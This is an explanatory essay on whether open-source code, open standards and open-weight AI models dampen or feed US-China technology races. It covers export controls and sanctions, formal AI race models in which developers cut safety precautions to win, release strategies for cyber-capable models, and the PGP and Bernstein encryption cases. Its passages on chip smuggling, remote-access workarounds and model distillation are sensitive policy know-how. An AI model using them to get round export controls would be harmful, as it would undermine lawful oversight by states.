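# Does open-source development dampen or feed great-power races in advanced technology?

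## What open development is, and how states restrict technology

Open development means publishing the working material of a technology (program code, a technical specification, the trained parameters of an AI model) so that people outside the organisation that made it can use it and usually change it. Engineers from rival states often work on the same open projects, while those states try to keep certain technologies from one another through export controls, sanctions and lists of restricted firms. Since the 1990s the two practices have come into conflict over encryption programs, chip standards, the Linux operating system and, most recently, AI models. People disagree about whether openness calms the rivalry between states or gives a rival capabilities it would otherwise lack.

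Open release makes it harder for a government to keep a technology at home, as two events of autumn 2026 show. On 15 October, customs officers at Malaysia's main airport stopped 30 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. According to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the senders had declared them as electric components, and officials believe a smuggling syndicate meant to send them on to another Asian country without a permit. Three weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the parameters of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the public download site Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Customs officers cannot intercept a public download as they did the servers. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that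 people can copy such a model, pass it on and run it on private machines where nobody can monitor it, and that this loss of control is permanent.

The contrast is slightly less sharp than it looks, because some hardware is smuggled out and not everyone who can download a model can run it. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology out of the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are openly available, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, and even the smaller size is far more than a single consumer machine can handle, as 问舟 (2026) calculated for the Chinese news site IT Home in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

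### Code, standards and weights

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The usual reference text is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). It requires developers to supply the source code (the text programmers write and edit) in the form a programmer would want to modify, and does not allow them to garble it deliberately.

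Two of its clauses matter for international politics. A licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, and it may not exclude a field of use. A licence that barred Chinese companies, or armies, would therefore not be open source. Under the annotations, a licence may remind users that export rules bind them, but it may not make those rules part of its own terms. If a program is to remain open source, any exclusion of a rival state has to come from the law, or from whoever runs the servers and decides on contributions.

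An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement. RISC-V, the example that recurs in disputes between the United States and China, is an instruction set architecture, which describes the basic commands through which software controls a processor. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, most companies that design general-purpose processors license such an architecture from Intel or the British firm Arm, whereas RISC-V is free to use. People often call RISC-V "open source", but a company that downloads it gets only the specification, and still has to design a processor that follows it, test the design, and find a factory able to make the chip.

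The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model answers. Under a short definition published alongside *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers, study it and modify it. The developer may well keep the training data and training code private. Someone who receives a program's source code has more or less what its programmers had, whereas someone who receives weights can adapt the model to new purposes but cannot repeat the training run. Licence terms also vary. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a licence specific to that model, so the free download does not by itself make the model open source.

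### What publication leaves scarce

Training or running a large model takes compute, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and deploy AI systems. Someone who downloads a model still needs the machines to run it. The US government has aimed its restrictions at this need for hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted exports to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also stopped Americans from servicing that equipment without permission, since chip factories need regular expert maintenance. Lawyers and policy analysts call a part of a supply chain a chokepoint when only a few actors control it and others cannot easily replace it. Advanced chips and the tools for making them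 are the standard example.

Skilled people are also scarce, and an open licence does not supply them. A published program is most useful to engineers who could nearly have written it themselves. Governments know this and track how many engineers they have. In a September 2026 Stanford HAI report, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart warn that American advantages over China in scientific and technical talent are narrowing rapidly.

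Hosted services are easier for states to restrict than the open material they carry. Code on a developer's own disk is out of a foreign government's reach, but the website where developers store, discuss and test it runs on someone else's servers, and the owner can close an account overnight. GitHub, the American company that hosts a large share of the world's open-source projects, offers people in Crimea free public repositories for open-source work but withholds private repositories and paid features. Providers can also withdraw rented computing. In early November 2026, TechNode carried a report that the American company Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to China's Tencent under pressure from Washington.

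Later that month BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

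The last scarce thing is influence over future versions. Anyone may alter their own copy of an open program, but the project's maintainers choose which changes go into the next official version, and the members of a standards body vote on the next edition of a standard. A government can interfere with these decisions even when it can't control the published text, and it can accidentally harm its own side. According to CSET, when the United States put export controls on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American firms had to withdraw from important telecoms standards bodies. BIS then wrote an exemption for standards work, which it later widened.

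### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls and sanctions are different instruments, though newspapers use the terms almost interchangeably, and the difference determines much of what happens to open projects. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Sanctions forbid dealings with named persons, firms or territories, regardless of what is exchanged. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers most export controls and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions. Mondaq's *A Primer on US Sanctions and Export Controls* describes much the same division. One transaction can violate both sets of rules. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About U.S. Export Controls* (2025) gives the example of an American who ships US-made goods to Iran without a licence.

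GitHub has to apply both tests to its own business. The export classification of the software that customers install on their own machines allows the company to send it to most countries without a licence. Whether a person may hold an account on GitHub's website depends on who they are and where they live, even if the code is harmless.

This distinction matters for open development because US export controls do not cover most technology and software that is already public, so publishing an item can remove it from their scope. Sanctions on a person still apply after publication, and an American company may break the law by providing that person with a service connected to freely available code.

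The best-known export-control list is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations and individuals. Nobody may send them the items specified in their entry without a licence. The regulation that BIS publishes allows a party to be listed on a reasonable belief that it is involved in, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee drawn from several departments and chaired by Commerce generally decides which parties to add or remove. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2004) includes an early example, the 13 Institute of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which is part of China's rocket industry.

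The Entity List names parties, as a sanctions list does, but it restricts only the movement of specified items to those parties. Americans may still buy from a listed company, as the encyclopedia article *Entity List* notes. Listed parties can also ask to be removed. A Chinese unit of the American electronics distributor Arrow was removed in November 2025, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025).

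The SDN List (for "Specially Designated Nationals") is a sanctions list, and it is much harsher. According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* page, the United States blocks a listed party's assets, and Americans generally may not deal with it. The Treasury added Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in April 2022. From then on, American suppliers needed the Treasury's permission to sell the bank servers or even office chairs. GitHub removes every feature from an account it identifies as belonging to an SDN, wherever the owner lives.

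China has built matching tools. In April 2025 its commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations, a measure that works like the Entity List, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The same month, the ministry put 11 American organisations on an "unreliable entity list". This measure is closer to a sanction, since it bars them from trade with China and from new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

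Both Chinese measures are suspended for two months from 10 November 2026, following trade talks with Washington. The United States has also suspended a September 2025 rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of the listed parties. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones that rule until 10 January 2027. The dates match so closely that both governments are probably using the measures as bargaining chips as well as barriers.

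### When competition becomes a race

A technology race is competition in which each state speeds up, or accepts more risk, because it fears that another will get the technology first. Competition between companies is a race in this sense only if it leads a government to change its own pace or standards of caution because of a foreign rival. A phone maker that comes second, for example, loses sales and tries again next year, and its government usually has little reason to respond.

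In practice the two overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises about AI development, distinguishes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Much of the present contest over AI seems to belong to the second group, and company heads now talk about rivalry between states as government ministers do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the importance of measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". Its authors fear a security dilemma, in which a step one state takes for its own safety makes another feel less safe and respond in kind.

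The clause about risk is as important as the one about speed, because a state can race without spending more money, by dropping a precaution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents the argument for doing so in Washington, where Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The more familiar phrase "arms race" fits badly because most of the capabilities that states pursue in AI are not purely military, as *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) observes, and because AI can make an economy more productive, which a stock of weapons does not. Any definition of this kind has a harder problem, which is that it depends on fear. Outsiders cannot see fear, and officials who want funding or lighter regulation have reason to profess it. A change in what a government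 does is better evidence, together with some sign that the rival was the reason.

### Four effects

When studying a single case, it helps to ask about four separate effects of openness, because whether openness calms or feeds a race is too broad a question.

Open publication helps a rival if it lets the rival do something it could not otherwise have done, or do it sooner. The comparison is with what the rival would have built, bought or stolen anyway, so a rival that already had an equally good tool gains nothing. If the rival does gain, the front-runner's lead, meaning the gap in time or capability between it and its nearest rival, may shrink.

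One side depends on another if it would suffer when the other stopped cooperating. Dependence can run in either direction, and it can reverse. Stanford HAI recounts that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, an American open-weight model from Meta. By the end of 2025, American developers were adopting Chinese open-weight models.

Duplicated work is the effort two states spend solving the same problem separately. It is mostly waste, though a second version can serve as a backup if the original fails or becomes unavailable.

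Political tension shows in what governments do to each other next, such as imposing a new restriction, retaliating or offering to talk. Of the four, it is the hardest to attribute to openness, because tariffs, elections and wars also affect it.

An invented example shows how the four can move in different directions. Suppose universities in a country called Norland publish an open-source program for designing jet engines. In neighbouring Sudria, 200 engineers are three years away from finishing a similar program. They abandon it and adopt Norland's, which saves 600 engineer-years of duplicated work. Sudria's air force also gets better engines three years earlier, which raises the rival's capability. Sudria, which had relied on nobody, now relies on Norland's maintainers for corrections. Norland's parliament, which had paid no attention to jet-engine software, holds angry hearings about it.

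A year later, Norland orders the project to shut out all Sudrian contributors. Sudria keeps its copy, so its air force loses very little. It assigns 50 engineers to maintain a separate version, called a fork, and they repeat work that Norlanders are also doing. Sudria now depends less on Norland, duplication has gone back up, and relations are worse than before. Someone concerned only with duplicated work would approve of the publication and regret the shut-out, while someone concerned only with Sudria's dependence on Norland would regret the publication and approve of the shut-out.

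## Two accounts of how openness affects a race, and what the models show

People who think openness calms a technology race and people who think it feeds one agree that published work spreads to rivals, but they disagree about how the front-runner and its rivals behave afterwards. Several researchers have modeled parts of this disagreement mathematically. The models resolve only some of it, but they make each side's assumptions explicit.

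### The case that openness calms a race

Coming first pays less if everyone soon has a good free substitute. The online essay *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* models this for a company that sells access to a closed AI model and whose daily revenue depends on how far its model beats the best free one. Suppose the free model has a quality of 1, the company's present model a quality of 2, and the successor it might train a quality of 4. Training the successor would raise the company's lead over the free model from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Now suppose the company expects a free model of quality 3 to appear halfway through the year. From then on, the successor's lead would be only 1 and the present model would earn nothing, so the gain from training the successor would fall to 1, and the company has less reason to pay for it.

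That argument is about profit. A reader commenting on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* agreed that open models probably weaken the profit motive for racing. Another possibility discussed in the comments is that a company would just aim to stay slightly ahead of the free model. But a government that wants military or diplomatic influence may want the next model more if its rival has a capable free one.

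In his 2017 article *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a version that applies better to states. If developers and their backers expect to share fully in the benefits of advanced AI even when someone else builds it first, they have less to gain from winning. That gives them less reason to put speed ahead of safety and makes cooperation easier.

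Openness also lets rivals see each other's work. A government that can inspect a foreign model does not have to guess what the model can do, and outside researchers can look for its faults. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may help safety more than performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He also expects openness about a project's goals to build trust.

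Rivals who build on the same program or standard share an interest in maintaining it. Each avoids paying for a separate version, and each would lose something if the other left. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *Calibrating Openness in AI*, calls properly calibrated openness "positive sum" because it builds talent and spreads technology faster. But a shared stake restrains a state only while that state would lose a lot by leaving. When Norland shut out Sudria's engineers in the invented example above, Sudria kept its copy and its air force lost very little.

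The best-known champions of open AI have defended it as a guard against monopoly. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" (quoted in Bostrom). Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the dangers of a few proprietary systems controlling what people read and watch were considerably greater than those of any imagined catastrophe from open models (reproduced by CSET). Neither argument implies that Washington and Beijing would slow down if everyone had the same models.

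Some supporters of openness defend it as a way to win the race rather than to calm it. The R Street Institute, in *Model Panic*, complains that fear of open-source AI is "ceding ground to China".

### The case that openness feeds a race

Much of the opposing argument also comes from Bostrom. If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers then work close to the frontier, and the front-runner's lead shrinks.

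A developer with a short lead is less able to take precautions without losing it. Bostrom imagines an AI system that is fully functional but needs another six months of work before its makers can control it reliably. A developer two years ahead could finish that work and still be first, but one only two months ahead would lose first place to someone less careful. The same problem arises if safety measures reduce performance. In his example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer far ahead could accept. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

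A release is also permanent, whereas a government that regrets an export ban can lift it.

Companies that sell closed models have made a related argument. According to Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026), Anthropic and other closed American developers urged policymakers to treat China's open models as a national security matter, and said Chinese firms were catching up by distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. These companies have a commercial interest in the argument because they compete with the free models, though that doesn't make them wrong. The distillation complaint is only partly about openness, because a rival can also distil a closed model by querying it.

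*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) replies that restriction may move risk elsewhere without reducing it. Gomes expects that people in countries that cannot get open-weight models and have no supervised alternative will use AI through informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, and turn to providers outside Western regulation. He reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. His argument is strongest for countries that could not train a leading model themselves, and bears less directly on China, which can.

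### The short run and the long run

Bostrom's view of openness depends on the time horizon. In the short run, he expects a small benefit, because publication spreads existing techniques faster and reduces duplicated effort. Over a period long enough for new research, the effect is less certain. Companies may invest less if they cannot profit from their discoveries, but researchers like to publish, and a company can still earn money from services built around free software. His best guess is that a developer who voluntarily becomes somewhat more open speeds up progress.

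Bostrom worries about openness in the final stage before extremely advanced AI. Anything published long before then would have spread anyway, so early openness may make little difference. A project could therefore start open and close later. But as Bostrom notes, if a developer can stop sharing when the stakes become high, rivals have no reason to believe that it will share the eventual prize. To reassure them, it would have to commit to staying open through the period when openness is most dangerous. His reasoning also implies that the case for publishing freely weakens as advanced AI gets nearer, and it is nearer now than in 2017.

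The shift towards computing power matters in a contest between states because they hold unequal shares of it. Gomes cites 2025 figures from the research group Epoch AI that give the United States roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. With those shares, the United States would stay well ahead even if both countries had equal access to algorithms. Openness might therefore cut the American lead by less than the feeding account implies, so long as advanced chips stay scarce. Openness would also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

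### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the starting point for much later work. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

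The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. A winner with safety 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that team. A team with enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, and one with enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

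Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let L be the leader's capability lead over the runner-up, E the level of enmity, and S the leader's safety level. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability S, and the runner-up gets 1 − E if it does. The runner-up's expected payoff is therefore S × (1 − E).

Alternatively, the runner-up can overtake by dropping precautions. It has to make up the whole lead, so its own safety level must fall just below S − L. Since it values its own success at 1, its expected payoff from overtaking is also about S − L. Overtaking does not pay as long as

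S − L ≤ S × (1 − E), which simplifies to S ≤ L / E.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which it still wins. That level is the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the ratio is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. The runner-up's expected payoff from staying behind is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To overtake, it must cut its own safety level to 0.2, which also gives an expected payoff of 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader instead chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up's expected payoff would be 0.25 from staying behind and about 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

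| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sharing halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sharing halves the lead and enmity | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This formula can express both accounts of openness. People who think openness feeds a race expect sharing to reduce the lead but barely change enmity, while those who think it calms a race expect enmity to fall by a larger proportion than the lead. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. The formula does not determine whether enmity or the lead would fall by the larger proportion.

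With an enmity of 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader is already completely safe, and because safety is capped at 1, halving the lead changes nothing. In this model, openness between friendly states therefore doesn't reduce safety, but between hostile states any lead given away does, unless hostility falls with it.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Contrary to the calming account, Armstrong and colleagues found that seeing a rival's work is often not reassuring. They compared teams that know every team's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own.

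For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, a one-in-three risk when each knows only its own, and a five-in-twelve risk when each knows both. A team that knows neither capability has, as far as it can tell, an even chance of winning whatever its true strength, so cutting some precautions improves its odds only slightly and exposes it to disaster each time it wins. But when two teams know they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut in precautions will decide the race.

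With less enmity, the order can partly reverse. In one case, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, which makes skimping on safety matter more relative to skill. The risk is then about 0.78 when teams know only their own capability and 0.67 when they know everyone's. It is still lowest, at 0.5, when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. In the model, then, seeing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk compared with private knowledge when the rivals are not very hostile.

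These results concern information about how capable the teams are. Publishing a model reveals what its developer can do and also gives others the ability to do it. A government could in principle do the first without the second, for example by letting a rival see test results while keeping the weights private. The formulas imply that this would make a close and hostile race more tense without spreading the benefits.

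More competitors also raise the risk when capabilities are public. With enmity and the range of capability both at 1, the risk is 0.67 for two teams and 0.83 for five. If open code lets three more teams into the race, this increase adds to the effect of any change in the lead.

The model is very simplified. It has a single finish line, every team is equally hostile to every other, and safety trades against speed at a fixed rate. Disaster comes only from the winner's own accident, so the model leaves out rivals who deliberately misuse a working system. It also assumes that the leader will use its lead to take precautions, though a real leader might use it to get further ahead.

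### Who chooses to open

Armstrong and colleagues take the level of openness as given, but in practice developers choose it. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) ask in *Why Open Source?* when that choice is rational. Their players may be companies or countries. A player that opens its model gains some progress from the wider community's corrections and improvements and from easier recruitment, but its competitors also gain because they can build on what it published. Each player wants to maximize its own position minus that of its best competitor.

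A player therefore opens its technology if it gains more from the community than its strongest competitor gains from the opening.

Suppose the leader stands at 10 and a laggard at 8 (the numbers are invented). If the laggard opens its model, it gains 1 from the community, while the leader, who already knows most of what is in the model, gains 0.3. The laggard gains 0.7 on the leader, so it opens. If the leader opened its model, it would also gain 1, but the laggard would gain 1.5, so the leader stays closed. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.3.

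Mladenovic and colleagues draw the same conclusion in general form, that players who are far behind have the most to gain from opening and the least to fear. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar result through an economic model of a company's decision. In that model, a larger quality lead over the open alternatives favours staying closed, and may even give the company a reason to make the open ecosystem work less well.

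This makes it harder to learn from real cases. If laggards open their models because they are behind, a gap that closes while many models are open is weak evidence that openness closed it. Openness may have been the cause, or it may have been only one of several ways the laggards tried to catch up. The laggards' motive also makes openness look less like a gesture of goodwill, since a player in this game opens to improve its relative position.

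The players care only about progress relative to their rivals and do not consider safety. The game also quickly becomes hard to analyze as the number of players grows. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that deciding whether it has a stable outcome in which some player chooses openness is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

### What happens after release

Two models published in 2026 start at a later stage, with a finished AI model that can both attack and defend computer systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory's choice between releasing the AI model to everyone, withholding it from everyone, and giving it to defenders first. Attackers and defenders then race over software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and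 then wait for users to install it.

The difference in length turns out to matter a great deal. With their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model that selected defenders received early, an attacker needs on average about seven weekly rounds to find and exploit a given flaw. A defender with the same model needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's average rises to nearly twelve, and the defender is ahead. (These sums leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a published patch.)

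Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having more capable models than attackers, but not from improvements that both sides share. When they gave both sides increasingly capable models, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare score barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. Giving only the defender the newest model raised the score to −9.47. The laboratory's best choice was to give defenders a 24-week head start.

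The estimates behind these numbers came from a panel of AI-simulated security experts who read benchmark results, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size. A larger problem with applying the model to states is that it treats one side as the defender and the other as the attacker. The United States and China each do both, so Beijing would see a head start for American defenders as a head start for American hackers.

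The model also assumes that the attacker cannot get the new capability until the laboratory releases it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops this assumption. While a laboratory withholds an AI model, a well-resourced adversary can steal it, distil it, build its own or use a foreign substitute. Defenders with less money, such as small hospitals, can also look for substitutes but may take longer. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, with a baseline of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

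After one year of withholding, the chance that a group still has no substitute is exp(−rate), which is about 0.39 for adversaries (rate 0.95) and 0.50 for defenders (rate 0.70). Release gives the model to everyone at once. If access is worth one unit of capability to either group, release therefore adds about 0.39 units of expected capability to adversaries after one year and 0.50 to defenders. Defenders gain more because they were less likely to have a substitute already.

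The equal unit is a simplification. In Commey's baseline, access is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10 units) than to defenders (0.95). The gains are then about 0.43 and 0.47, so their order stays the same, but by a narrow margin.

The rates are illustrative assumptions, and other choices can reverse the result. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 0.82 units to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders. Even at the baseline rates, the larger gain for defenders does not by itself justify release, because adversaries gain too, and a unit of capability may do more harm in an attacker's hands than good in a defender's. Casual attackers, who could not have found a substitute, gain almost the full unit. Release is also permanent, so any lasting harm counts against it.

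Commey puts these considerations into a fuller model. Under his baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give the AI model to selected defenders for 1.72 years and then release it with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards does almost as well. Permanent restriction does worse, and release with minimal safeguards does worst. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions he tested, but that share changed considerably when he widened or narrowed the ranges. It depends on his assumptions and should not be read as the probability that this policy is best.

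A head start also helps only if defenders use it in time. At Commey's baseline rates, the selected defenders have about a 70 per cent chance of putting protection in place within a one-year window and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders are slow and adversaries quick (rates of 0.5 and 4), the chance falls to 11 per cent.

Landolt and Commey disagree mainly about whether the rival has another source of the technology. If it has none, public release gives up a useful lead. But if the rival already has an equivalent model, withholding release doesn't reduce its capability and deprives defenders of a tool. The second case is often more plausible for a large state with its own laboratories, though this varies by technology.

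### Does talk of a race create one?

All of these models take the rivalry as given, but some writers think politicians and company heads are helping to create it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* traces how a race narrative took hold in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that can match people at most mental work. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet the paper argues that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and it warns Washington against provoking the race it fears. It also cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who titled an essay on the subject "The most dangerous fiction".

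The claim is that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. American officials say that China is racing and speed up, and Chinese officials respond by racing, which makes the original statement true. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a speech that persuades a government to dread its rival's success raises enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a rise in enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2, without any change in the technology.

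The reply is that states have an incentive to race whatever anyone says, because each has reason to fear the others' progress if the first to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* itself describes how that possibility could set off a security dilemma. Officials who talk about the danger may therefore be describing it more than inventing it.

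The reply convinces me that a motive exists, but I am less sure how strong it is. Nobody knows how large the advantage of being first would be, and that uncertainty gives leaders' statements more influence over what governments believe. Open releases also affect those beliefs because they are so visible. The R Street Institute describes China's release of the DeepSeek R1 model in January 2025 as a "strategic shock", and Caixin Global calls the Kimi K3 release of July 2026 a wake-up call. A closed model of the same quality, used quietly inside one company, might have alarmed Washington less.

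### What the models leave to evidence

The effect of openness on the lead can in principle be measured, but not by comparing release dates alone. Commey cites AISI's finding that leading open-weight models match closed models from four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks, but points out that this lag is not the time a particular actor needs to find a substitute. He lists that time among six unmeasured quantities, which also include how quickly defenders turn access into working protection and how many attackers exist only because a model is free.

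Enmity has no unit of measurement, and the best available proxy is how governments treat each other after their engineers have shared work. Safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so evidence that sharing reduced both would not show whether it made the race safer unless it also showed which fell by a larger proportion.

It is also uncertain who cuts corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader drops precautions because a rival is close behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports instead that the pressure came from being behind. If real laggards behave this way, a release that helps them catch up could make them more careful, even though it leaves the leader less room for caution.

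## Encryption code and the exemption for published software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, it was used mainly by diplomats and soldiers, but by the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run encryption that a government could not easily break. The United States classed such programs as munitions and put them on a State Department list made up mostly of weapons. Exporters of strong encryption struggled to get licences, as Zimmermann (1995) complained in *Author's preface to the book*.

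### PGP, online and on paper

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He hurried to release it in June 1991 because a Senate bill urged makers of communications systems to give the government a way to read messages. According to Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, a friend posted the program to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Despite the label, engineers around the world copied the program and rewrote so much of it that by 1994 very little of Zimmermann's own code remained.

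Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether the spread of PGP abroad had broken export law. In January 1996 they closed the case without charges and declined to give reasons. Zimmermann's lawyer guessed at the reasons in *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). His client might not have broken the law, or the government might have feared that a court would rule that posting a program on an American site was not an "export", or strike down the export law as unconstitutional. He also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

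The State Department had already allowed the export of a textbook containing encryption code, and Zimmermann thought officials would find it politically awkward to ban a book available in any public library. So in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book, printed so that it could be scanned back into a working file. In 1997 his company did the same with a newer version. Copies went legally to Europe, where people scanned them and recovered the code, according to Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*.

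By then President Clinton had moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules still let printed code leave the country freely but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. Commerce reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle partly to mock these rules. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption around such a function. Its source code omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, an English description of it and his academic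 paper. It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued.

Bernstein won in the district court. On appeal, two of three Ninth Circuit judges held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that the licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They also set no deadline for applications referred to the President and barred courts from reviewing refusals.

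The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs. Judge Nelson dissented because he saw encryption source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine. In his view, Bernstein could challenge the rules as applied to his own work but could not have them struck down as a whole.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew this opinion less than five months after issuing it, when it ordered a rehearing before a larger panel on 30 September 1999 (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued, without success, that the new rules were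 still too burdensome. The withdrawn opinion is not binding law, although people often cite the case as having established that code is speech.

The other main case produced an opinion that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under its controls, and that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it.

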